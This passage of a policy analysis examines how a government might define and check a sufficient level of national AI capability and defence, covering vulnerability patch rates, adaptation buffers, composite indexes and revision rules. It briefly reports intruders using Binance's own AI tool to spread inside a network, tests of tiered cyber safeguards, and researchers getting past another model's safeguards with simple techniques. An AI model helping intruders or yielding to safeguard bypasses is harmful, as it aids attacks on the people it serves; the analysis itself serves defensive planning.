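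Anthropic also reports that serious flaws take an average of two weeks to patch. An average like this can leave out flaws that nobody has patched yet, which may be why it sounds quick beside the 14 per cent figure. A drafter should instead ask for the share of flaws still open after 30, 90 and 180 days.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic's reason is that publishing a flaw before users have a patch would help attackers. That is a fair reason for a delay, but outsiders cannot check the totals in the meantime. Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while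 its disclosure ledger listed 202. A later VulnCheck post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives the ledger's figures for 2 November.

| What the open-source count includes | Fixed | Total | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers, May | 75 | 530 | 14% |
| All findings, September, by the dashboard | 421 | 26,153 | 1.6% |
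| All findings, September, by the ledger | 202 | 26,153 | 0.8% |
| Findings made public, November | 217 | 7,349 | 3.0% |
| All findings, November | 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% |

VulnCheck calls the last figure "a staggering failure". The problem is real, because Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in the two months to November while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. But the 37,966 findings include many that nobody has yet confirmed or reported to a maintainer, and the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Mozilla made in their own products. A fairer measure of coverage would be the share of serious, confirmed flaws that maintainers have patched.

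Someone still has to decide which flaws are serious. Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3 per cent there. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

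VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far used only two. Perhaps most of the flaws are of little use to an attacker. But defenders had a head start on them, and attackers had comparable models for only the last few months of the period, so the figure is weak evidence of how many such flaws attackers will use in 2027.

Verizon's 2026 study describes how defenders were doing before Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that attackers used software flaws in 31 per cent of the incidents studied and stolen passwords in 13 per cent. The time to fully repair a critical flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. The researchers think organisations' growing inability to keep up with patches probably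 mattered more than AI, but they expect new models to make the patching problem worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

Verizon also found that organisations had fully repaired 26 per cent of critical flaws, compared with the 65 per cent closed within 28 days in Abbasi's data. Much of the difference probably comes from what each figure counts. If a company has a flaw on ten machines and fixes nine, it has closed 90 per cent of the instances but hasn't fully repaired the flaw. The stricter count is better for a standard when one unrepaired machine is enough to let an intruder in.

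Coverage can also fall while defenders do more, so the number of repairs alone can mislead. In 2025 organisations fixed 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaw, 30 per cent more than the year before. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 per cent, as Abbasi reports.

### When the victim's own AI helps the intruder

The list of assets also has to include the defenders' own AI tools. In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* describes how they first got into two engineers' computers through a sham job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. On 20 October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

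Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that the rest of the attack didn't need an AI model and that this was the first large incident in which a victim's own AI was publicly known to have played such a part. But the intruders were already inside when they used the AI tool. Patching flaws would not have been enough, because a tool can work as designed for the wrong person. An organisation should count such a tool as protected only if it has limited what the tool can reach and tested those limits with a mock attacker logged in as an employee.

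### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". This is the time that early access gives defenders, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore track who is training the most advanced models, which need huge data centres, but it can't permanently prevent the spread of a particular skill, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. To do that, it would have to monitor people's laptops after a few years. Toner concludes that controls on access are useful mainly to delay the spread while society prepares.

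Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, or forecasters can recognise sooner that it is coming. In the example, a reliable warning four months before the model existed would have given defenders ten months in all, which at λ = 0.15 is enough to cover 78 per cent of assets instead of 59 per cent. The preparations don't have to involve AI, and Toner's list includes training for infrastructure companies and plans for recovering from a major attack.

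Forecasts in 2026 were unreliable. In June, Anthropic expected models with the hacking skills of Mythos to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Two months later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which Anthropic regards as comparable. Glasswing's first partners therefore had a buffer of about four months, in which defenders working at λ = 0.15 would have covered 45 per cent.

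Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the company gave access in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, most of which provide critical infrastructure. These organisations had less time, about two months before GLM-5.3. Organisations outside the programme benefited only by installing the patches that others wrote. A national figure should therefore use a separate start date for each group of defenders.

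The idea of preparing society for a capability, instead of only restricting it, predates Toner's term. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. A society can do this by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage afterwards.

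Recovery therefore belongs in the measure of coverage. Suppose criminals launch 100 attacks on waterworks in a year, and 10 succeed. If each stops the water for five days, the total is 50 days without water. Stronger software that halves the number of successful attacks would cut the total to 25 days. Staff who can restart the pumps by hand within a day, without any AI, would instead cut it to at most 10 days.

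Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work. A new technique could suddenly make models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If several threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic or political turmoil, Toner would not "particularly like our chances".

### Defending against disease

The same steps work for biological threats, though repairs take longer. The stated threat might be someone using AI to help cause an outbreak of a known disease. Toner cites an OpenAI assessment that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and concludes that the adaptation buffer for this capability had already begun.

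Toner, who disclaims expertise in biology, lists several defences: checks on access to sensitive services and materials, including orders for synthetic DNA; better monitoring for outbreaks; stocks of protective equipment; and vaccines or drugs that work against many diseases. Officials can measure each of these, for example by the days needed to detect an outbreak or the share of health workers who could have a good mask within a week. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means doctors face an eighth as many cases when they start to respond.

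Averages can be misleading here too, because attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't check orders. If suppliers check 95 per cent of DNA orders, they may stop far fewer than 95 per cent of attackers. Physical defences also take longer to supply than software fixes. A software company can send a patch to a million customers in a day, but a country short of a million masks needs a factory to make them. For the biological part of a standard, stocks and production capacity built in advance therefore matter more than how quickly defenders respond to a new model.

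### Threats that nobody has listed

Nobody can measure coverage against a threat that nobody has thought of. FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video, contained a flaw for 16 years. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it before Mythos Preview found it. An official in March 2026 would reasonably have counted FFmpeg as well tested, because people didn't learn of the flaw until April.

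If two teams search independently, as with the lists of assets, comparing their results gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If one team finds 200 flaws, the other finds 150, and 100 of these are found by both, there are probably about 300 in total, of which about 50 are still unfound. But teams with similar tools tend to miss the same flaws. Two teams using the best methods of 2025 would both have missed the one in FFmpeg, and their agreement would have made them overconfident.

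Officials can do more about unknown ways of causing a known harm. Backups, manual valves and networks divided so that an intruder in the billing office can't reach the pumps all work whichever flaw the attacker uses. Inspectors can test these protections by starting a mock attack from inside the network, as if an unknown flaw had already let them in, and timing how long the staff take to restore service. A waterworks that passes has some protection even against flaws that no model has found yet.

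The measure leaves out harms that nobody has imagined, so it can't support a claim that a country is 95 per cent safe from AI. It can support a narrower claim, such as that 95 per cent of the population gets its water from sites that withstood a stated attack using the models available on a stated date. A nuclear-armed state may hope to deter other states from inflicting the largest unimagined harms by threatening retaliation.

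### The same model finds flaws for attack

A model that finds flaws for defenders to fix also finds them for attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges this and describes how the company responds by giving vetted defenders more freedom than the public. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access. The lowest is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and the next adds authorised mock attacks. The highest has the fewest safeguards and is for a limited set of organisations Anthropic has verified.

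Anthropic tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 hacking tasks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. At the lowest level of special access they blocked 46, The Hacker News reports. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. The safeguards can keep a purely defensive account from doing most offensive work, but a criminal who stole a mock attacker's account would have the model's full abilities. Anthropic can also restrict only its own models, and its researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques.

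Defenders have some advantages over attackers who use the same model. They can read their own code, search it for flaws before release, and protect millions of users with one patch. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Which side gains more depends largely on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders install patches. The exposure formula can give a rough estimate.

Suppose wider access to a new model would raise the defenders' rate from 0.15 to 0.2 a month, but the extra accounts would make theft more likely and bring attackers' access forward from month six to month five. Average exposure would fall from 2.7 months to 1.8, so the wider access would be worth the risk. If attackers instead got the model at month three, average exposure would still be about 2.7 months and the country would gain nothing. A government considering whether to admit another hundred organisations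 should therefore estimate both how much faster they would close their flaws and how likely they are to lose control of the model. An organisation that would find thousands of flaws but install few patches would add to the risk of theft without shortening exposure much.

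## Combining the measures into one verdict

Measures of compute, models, deployment and defence can give different results for the same country. The United States leads in chips and models but ranked only 24th for the share of people using generative AI in late 2025, according to GeekWire. A minister who asks whether the country has enough AI still wants one answer, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining the results into one verdict.

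### Two states, several rules

Two invented states show how much depends on the rule. Each has a score from 0 to 100 on the four measures.

| Measure | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 90 | 30 |
| Models | 85 | 75 |
| Deployment | 40 | 70 |
| Defence | 35 | 60 |

State A has enormous data centres and excellent models, but it makes little use of them and leaves most of its waterworks open to attack. State B has far fewer chips and better protection. The table below gives the verdict under six versions of the rule.

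| Rule | State A | State B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 62.5 | 58.75 | A ahead |
| Average, weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40% | 52 | 63 | B ahead |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 57.2 | 55.4 | A ahead |
| Geometric mean, weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40% | 47.8 | 61.3 | B ahead |
| Lowest score | 35 | 30 | A ahead |
| Minimum of 50 on each measure | Fails on deployment and defence | Fails on compute | Neither has enough |

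A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights here are 10 per cent for compute, 20 per cent for models, 30 per cent for deployment and 40 per cent for defence. A smaller change in the weights would also reverse the verdict. If the other three measures keep equal weights, A leads only while compute counts for more than 20 per cent. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, A leads under about 55 per cent of them.

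The weights determine how much of one measure makes up for a shortfall in another. When they are equal, ten points of compute make up for ten points of defence. If A buys chips until its compute score reaches 100, its average rises from 62.5 to 65, though its waterworks are as exposed as before. If its defence score fell to 25 at the same time, its average would stay at 62.5. With the second set of weights, a point of defence is worth four points of compute. This weakens the incentive to buy chips, but an agency will still buy them if five points of compute cost the same as one point of defence.

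A geometric mean multiplies the scores together instead of adding them:

geometric mean = (compute × models × deployment × defence)^(1/4)

This formula gives the four measures equal weight and penalises uneven results. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes a way to rate individual AI systems, uses a weighted version in which a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. For state A, a point of defence now raises the score about as much as 2.6 points of compute, because A's defence score is much lower. If defence fell to 25 while compute rose to 100, A's score would drop from 57.2 to 54.0. But if compute rose to 100 and defence stayed the same, A's score would still rise, to 58.7.

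Under the lowest-score rule, more chips would not raise A's overall score. The rule still ranks A above B, because A's lowest score, 35 for defence, is higher than B's, 30 for compute. That comparison makes sense only if a point means the same on both scales, but a shortage of chips does not seem worse than a water supply that criminals can turn off.

With separate minimums, A can't pass by buying chips either, and the official can see what each state lacks. A has to protect its waterworks and put its AI to use, while B has to get more computing power. Two rivals can also both pass, whereas a ranking puts one below the other unless they tie.

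The remaining option is to report the results separately. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) judges the United States and China on each of seven dimensions, including hardware, energy, finance and military use, and gives no numerical score. This avoids false precision and keeps the American advantage in hardware distinct from the Chinese one in energy. The bank's analysts still conclude that the United States has a "meaningful overall lead". They must have weighed the dimensions against each other to reach that conclusion, but a reader can't check how. If a government published only separate results, newspapers would probably combine them into an overall verdict in the same way.

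### How published rankings combine their measures

Most national AI rankings use averages. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford University compares 36 countries on 42 indicators. Stanford scales each indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, then averages the indicators within each of eight groups: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. A weighted average of the eight group scores gave the United States 70.06 for 2023, China 40.17 and Britain 27.21.

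State B would do badly in this ranking, because none of the 42 indicators measures protection against attack. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the share of businesses that use AI, but found that the surveys covered too few countries. Four senior members of the Stanford team each chose weights independently, and the tool uses the median of their choices as the default. They thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but gave them less weight because the data were limited, so the weights reflect ease of measurement as well as importance. Users can change the weights with sliders, which is useful for exploring the data but would also let a minister search for a flattering result.

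The ranking is also updated slowly compared with the leads it might be used to judge, which evaluators measure in months. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) includes data only up to 2024, and the next update is due at the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AIgazine reports that in the 2025 edition the United States scored 78.60 overall but came third per person, with 27.29, behind Luxembourg and Singapore.

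The Global AI Index, from the news company Tortoise Media, uses seven components. In 2023 the weights were 26 per cent for research, 24 for commercial ventures, 15 for talent, 14 for development, 11 for infrastructure, 6 for the operating environment and 4 for government strategy. Tortoise, like Stanford, gave less weight to components with incomplete data. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) tested the 2023 edition, which ranked 62 countries. They replaced its weights with many random sets and checked which countries usually ranked ahead of others.

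The United States and China stayed first and second. Britain fell from fourth to seventh and Germany rose from eighth to fifth. Across the whole list, about three in ten pairs of countries swapped order. The ranking changed less, and the top four stayed in place, when the random weights kept Tortoise's order of importance. Lower down, moving one percentage point of weight from the operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea trade places. The American lead is robust because it doesn't depend on one or two components. Countries with different strengths, like states A and B, can easily change places when the weights change.

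Campello and colleagues also found that research scores had correlations of about 0.85 with the scores for development and commercial ventures. Research had the largest weight, so the index counted much the same strength several times. Compute and model scores overlap similarly, because chips train the models, so a plain average may credit state A twice. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) deals with this by treating two very closely correlated variables as a single indicator.

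The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* combines a weighted average with a penalty. It assesses how 135 countries govern AI, but its method could also be applied to capability. Government policy makes up 60 per cent of the average, background conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity 30 per cent, and civil society 10 per cent. The index then cuts a country's final score by 4 per cent for one documented government use of AI that poses an unacceptable risk to rights, rising to 10 per cent for four or more, so that good scores elsewhere cannot fully cancel out misuse.

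If state A lost 10 per cent of its score for being undefended, its equal-weight average would drop from 62.5 to 56.25, putting it behind B. A could still retake the lead by raising its compute score to 100 and its models score to 87. A fixed penalty makes it harder for an undefended state to lead, but high enough scores on other measures can offset it.

The choice of formula sometimes has little effect on the rankings. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI becomes sentient, switched from an ordinary average to a geometric mean, and countries moved by only about one place on average. Shifting a few percentage points of weight between its two heaviest categories changed even less. The two kinds of mean give similar rankings when each country's scores are fairly even, so a drafter should try both and look closely at any country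 that moves.

The choice of measures in an index can matter more than their weights. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) ranks China first and the United States tenth because it measures the whole AI economy as well as frontier models and compute. The Global AI Index from WITSA (2026), an alliance of technology trade associations, combines 83 indicators into seven groups. One of the two groups that track a country's overall score most closely covers the formation and funding of AI companies. Start-up activity may interest an investor, but it doesn't show whether a country has a backup for its power grid.

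In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) measured how far the rankings disagree. The average correlation between five major indexes was 47 per cent, and it fell to 33 per cent when two newer ones were included. China's best and worst ranks were 31 places apart, compared with 4 for the United States. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in date and in the countries covered. But even the scores for innovation and research, which are supposed to measure similar things, correlated at only 58 per cent on average. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies or chasing patents. State A would be making the same mistake, at greater expense, if it bought chips to improve its average.

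### Computing power that can't simply be added up

Even a single measure can mislead if it adds unlike things together. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the European Union and concludes that a national supercomputer, a private training cluster and a commercial cloud region are not equivalent. A public supercomputer can serve researchers and government bodies that couldn't afford their own, but it may be unsuitable for training AI models. A company's cluster may be able to train a frontier model, but outsiders rarely know how many chips it has or how heavily they are used. A cloud region lets small organisations rent computing power, but its existence doesn't show how many AI chips it contains.

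Two states with 30,000 chips each could therefore get the same compute score but be in very different positions during an attack. One state's chips might be in a public facility that the government's network defenders can use at once, while the other's might belong to a company that is using all of them to train a commercial model. Stanford's tool takes its computing capacity figures from the Top500, a public list of supercomputers that includes few clusters whose owners don't submit them.

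Prabhakar and colleagues keep computing power out of their policy score and describe each type separately. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) similarly objects to adding together money, numbers of researchers, hours of computing and elapsed time. Instead of using a total, it compares each country with the median on each of the five components of the composite index that the OECD (2026) published in February. The OECD's table covers 38 countries but not China, so an American official couldn't use it to compare the United States with China.

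### What the scores assume

The scores of 90 and 30 in the two-state example depend on how the scale is defined. On a scale like Stanford's, they also depend on the other countries in the table. Suppose state C builds enough chips to double the top of the compute scale, while the bottom stays at zero. A's compute score falls from 90 to 45 and B's from 30 to 15. With equal weights, A's average drops to 51.25 and B's to 55, so B overtakes A although each has the same number of chips as before.

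Fixed reference points solve this problem. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025), an index of the United States and Chinese regions, sets high and low values in advance from sources such as international benchmarks and policy goals. A sufficiency standard needs scores like these because they change only when the country itself changes. The high value should be the level that protection requires, regardless of what the best country has achieved.

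The type of scale also affects the result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) scores countries' notable AI models on a logarithmic scale with a top value of 663 models. A country with 66 models gets 6.4 out of 10, but would get 1 on a proportional scale. If A has 900,000 chips, B has 300,000 and the top of the scale is a million, a proportional scale gives the original scores of 90 and 30, while the logarithmic formula gives 99 and 91. With equal weights, B would then lead by 74 to 65.

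The drafter has to know what the compute score is for before choosing its scale. Direct proportion is better for counting how many copies of a model a state can run, while the scaling laws suggest that a logarithmic scale is a better guide to how good a model the chips could train.

Missing data can also change the verdict, and the usual remedies can give a country a higher score for having no data. Stanford fills a gap with the median of the other countries. If the median defence score were 50, state A could raise its average from 62.5 to 66.25 by not reporting its own 35. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* leaves zeros out of the average, presumably because a zero there often means no figure exists. Under that convention, A's average would rise to 71.7 if its defence score fell to zero.

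The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* fills most gaps in its data with the average for countries of similar income in the same region. When its auditors entered zeros instead, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by ten or more places in the ranking. A security standard should count a missing result as a failure until someone does the inspection. Otherwise, an agency that suspects its waterworks are badly protected has a reason not to inspect them.

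### A rule for "enough"

An average suits a league table, because readers want to know roughly which countries are most active in AI, and it does little harm if strength in research makes up for weakness in education. The publisher should report the range of ranks each country gets under different reasonable weights, so that readers don't make too much of the difference between fifth and sixth place.

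Separate minimums suit a sufficiency standard because extra chips can't make up for being unable to restart a water pump, but the drafter has to justify each one. State B failed on compute although it was better defended than A. If B can run everything its defenders need with the chips it has, or can rely on an ally for the rest, a compute minimum of 50 is higher than its security requires. Each minimum should come from the functional criterion, and the minimums needn't be equal. The table below uses invented requirements and shows what share of each one the two states meet.

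| Measure | Required score | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 25 | 360% | 120% |
| Models | 70 | 121% | 107% |
| Deployment | 50 | 80% | 140% |
| Defence | 80 | 44% | 75% |

Both states still fail, but B now falls short only on defence. The lowest share is now a useful summary, because every figure is a fraction of what the state needs. B's official can tell the minister that the country does not have enough capability, and that its defence score is three quarters of what is required. Anything above 100 per cent doesn't count, so A can't improve its result by buying more chips. The shares also reduce the main problem with a minimum, which is that a state just below the line fails and one just above it passes.

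One advantage of averages over minimums is that random errors partly cancel out. If four scores have independent errors of about 10 points each, their average has an error of only about 5. With minimums, each added test is another chance to fail a state wrongly. If a state meets all four minimums and each test has an independent 90 per cent chance of recording that correctly, the state will pass all four only about 66 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, each test would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time.

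The drafter should therefore set only a few minimums and spend the inspection budget on testing them well. If all 42 of Stanford's indicators became minimums, each with a test of the same 90 per cent reliability, a state that met every minimum would pass all the tests about once in 80 attempts.

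## Keeping the level current and checking whether it is met

A required score of 25 for compute or 80 for defence starts to go out of date as soon as it is calculated. Developers keep learning to get more from each chip, so a rival can become more dangerous without buying more chips. If AI also starts to improve faster, a six-month lag will mean a larger gap in capability than it did before. The official therefore needs a rule for revising the required level and enough evidence to judge whether the country still meets it.

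### The same chips do more each year

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. It rises as they find better methods and better training data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a rival's unchanged stock of chips does three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. A rival with 10,000 chips could then do a job that takes 90,000 today. For other numbers:

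months until the stock is enough = 12 × ln(chips needed today / chips held) / ln(yearly gain)

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four earlier ones into a central rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. That rate mainly describes running models, and estimates for training can be much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. The table applies these rates to the rival with 10,000 chips.

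| Estimate | Yearly gain | After a year, 10,000 chips do the work of | Months until they can do the 90,000-chip job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5 | 15,000 | 65 |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5 | 25,000 | 29 |
| Tadepalli, high end | 7.5 | 75,000 | 13 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 100,000 | 11 |
| MIRI | 60 | 600,000 | 6 |

Estimates of how long the official has range from six months to more than five years. They differ so much partly because companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and partly because models get close to the maximum score on most tests before anyone can measure a long trend.

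A rival that is behind can copy, which is a reason to assume the higher rates. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that learned from a larger one and kept 97 per cent of its ability for 3 per cent of the training compute. But a rival whose stock of compute never grows may miss part of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute a developer uses. One was the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in small training runs and 26 in runs thirty times as large. Even the larger runs were far smaller than real ones, so nobody knows how far the pattern holds. A sensible official would plan on a rate of 2.5 and check whether the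 country could cope with 10.

Criminals usually have a budget rather than a stock of chips, so the price matters more to them. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance in maths, science and games of skill has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, an attack that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

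### Six months at twice the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Much of the public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

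dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post with redrawn versions of METR's graph, uses a trend of 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. A six-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of 7 or 8 points and now means 14 or 15. A clause that lets the country fall "no more than six months behind" now allows twice the gap its drafter had in mind. To keep the old gap, the drafter would have to change the limit to about three months.

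That calculation assumes the rival also speeds up, six months after the leader. If the leader doubles its pace and the rival keeps its old pace, the lag grows from six months to nine within a year, and the gap in ability triples. An official who sees the lag lengthen can't conclude that the rival has become less dangerous.

The review schedule also depends on whether progress has sped up for good or only jumped once. After a single jump, the official would have to reset the level once, but after a lasting acceleration, reviews have to come twice as often, and perhaps more often later. METR's estimate of the increase is 1.9 times, or 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but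 thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits quite well. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's own help with research, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

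### Four ways to revise the level

The simplest rule is to set a fixed review date. Its main drawback is that error builds up before the review. The table shows how many times as much a rival can do with the same stock at the end of each interval as at the start.

| Time between reviews | Efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year | Efficiency rises 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5 | 10 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 3.2 |
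| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Yearly reviews are too slow at either rate, while monthly ones would leave inspectors little time to test each waterworks properly. Anyone who knows the date of a review can also plan around it. A rival can hold back its best model until the week after it, and an agency can fix the sites it expects inspectors to visit and neglect the rest.

A trigger instead starts a revision when a test result crosses a line, for example when a model available to attackers turns half of a secret set of software flaws into working attacks. This catches a jump between review dates, but evaluators have to test every important model as it appears, and some results will cross the line by chance. If a monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of a false crossing, there will be at least one false trigger in 46 per cent of years. Requiring two crossings in a row cuts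 that to under 3 per cent but delays the revision by a month. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, and a test on which every model already scores 98 per cent can't trigger a revision.

Developers can most easily game a trigger when they do the measuring themselves. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the boost that AI gave the company's research as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)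 agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

None of this proves bad faith, but when a trigger is set at exactly 2 and the measurement error is far larger than 0.03, whoever writes the report decides whether the trigger has been met. A drafter could have an outside body measure the index and treat the trigger as met when the upper end of that body's estimate exceeds the threshold. METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a trigger at 2 would have been met under this rule.

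Automatic indexing updates the level by formula, without a meeting. Suppose a government investigates any unexplained cluster of 10,000 chips, because a dangerous model takes that many to train. As training becomes more efficient, the government has to lower this threshold to keep catching the same model. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the same argument about legal thresholds on training compute. If the formula assumes that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the threshold falls to 1,600 chips after two years. If efficiency actually grew by a factor of 10 each year, 100 chips are enough to train the model by then, and the threshold is sixteen times too high.

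Indexing takes little effort, but someone has to supply the rate, and developers hold most of the data. A developer that wants to avoid inspection has a reason to keep its efficiency gains secret, while an agency that wants more inspectors will prefer the highest available estimate. As the threshold falls, it also covers more and more ordinary businesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that treaty inspectors would have to monitor more compute as efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* adds that the whole approach probably fails once a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

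Under the remaining rule, expiry, the level lapses after, say, two years unless the legislature renews it. McNamara's limit on missiles stayed in force long after multiple warheads had undermined it, and an expiry date would at least have forced a debate. The drawbacks are the time it takes legislators and the risk of ending up with no standard. Opponents can end the standard by doing nothing, and supporters of a bigger budget can refuse to renew the standard until they get it. The drafter can weaken both tactics by choosing what happens on expiry. For example, the old level could stay in force, but the agency could be barred from buying new chips until the legislature votes.

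The harm a standard is meant to prevent, such as cutting off water to more than 1 per cent of people for over 48 hours, can stay the same for years. The figures derived from it for chips, test scores and months need a review every quarter, or sooner if an outside tester's trigger is met. They also need an expiry date in case the reviews become a formality. Indexing is useful mainly as a stopgap between reviews.

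### Schedules built on forecasts

If the standard set the levels for 2027, 2028 and 2029 now, they would be only as good as the forecasts behind them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own. He had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members. He then forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. A government that had used his forecasts to schedule a defensive measure for when models reached 90 per cent would have planned it for 2029 or 2030, about three years too late.

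Other groups did worse. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one such problem in September 2026. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

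The drafter can't fix this by moving every forecast earlier. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and short-range forecasts have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test whose result would have mattered most for a security standard.

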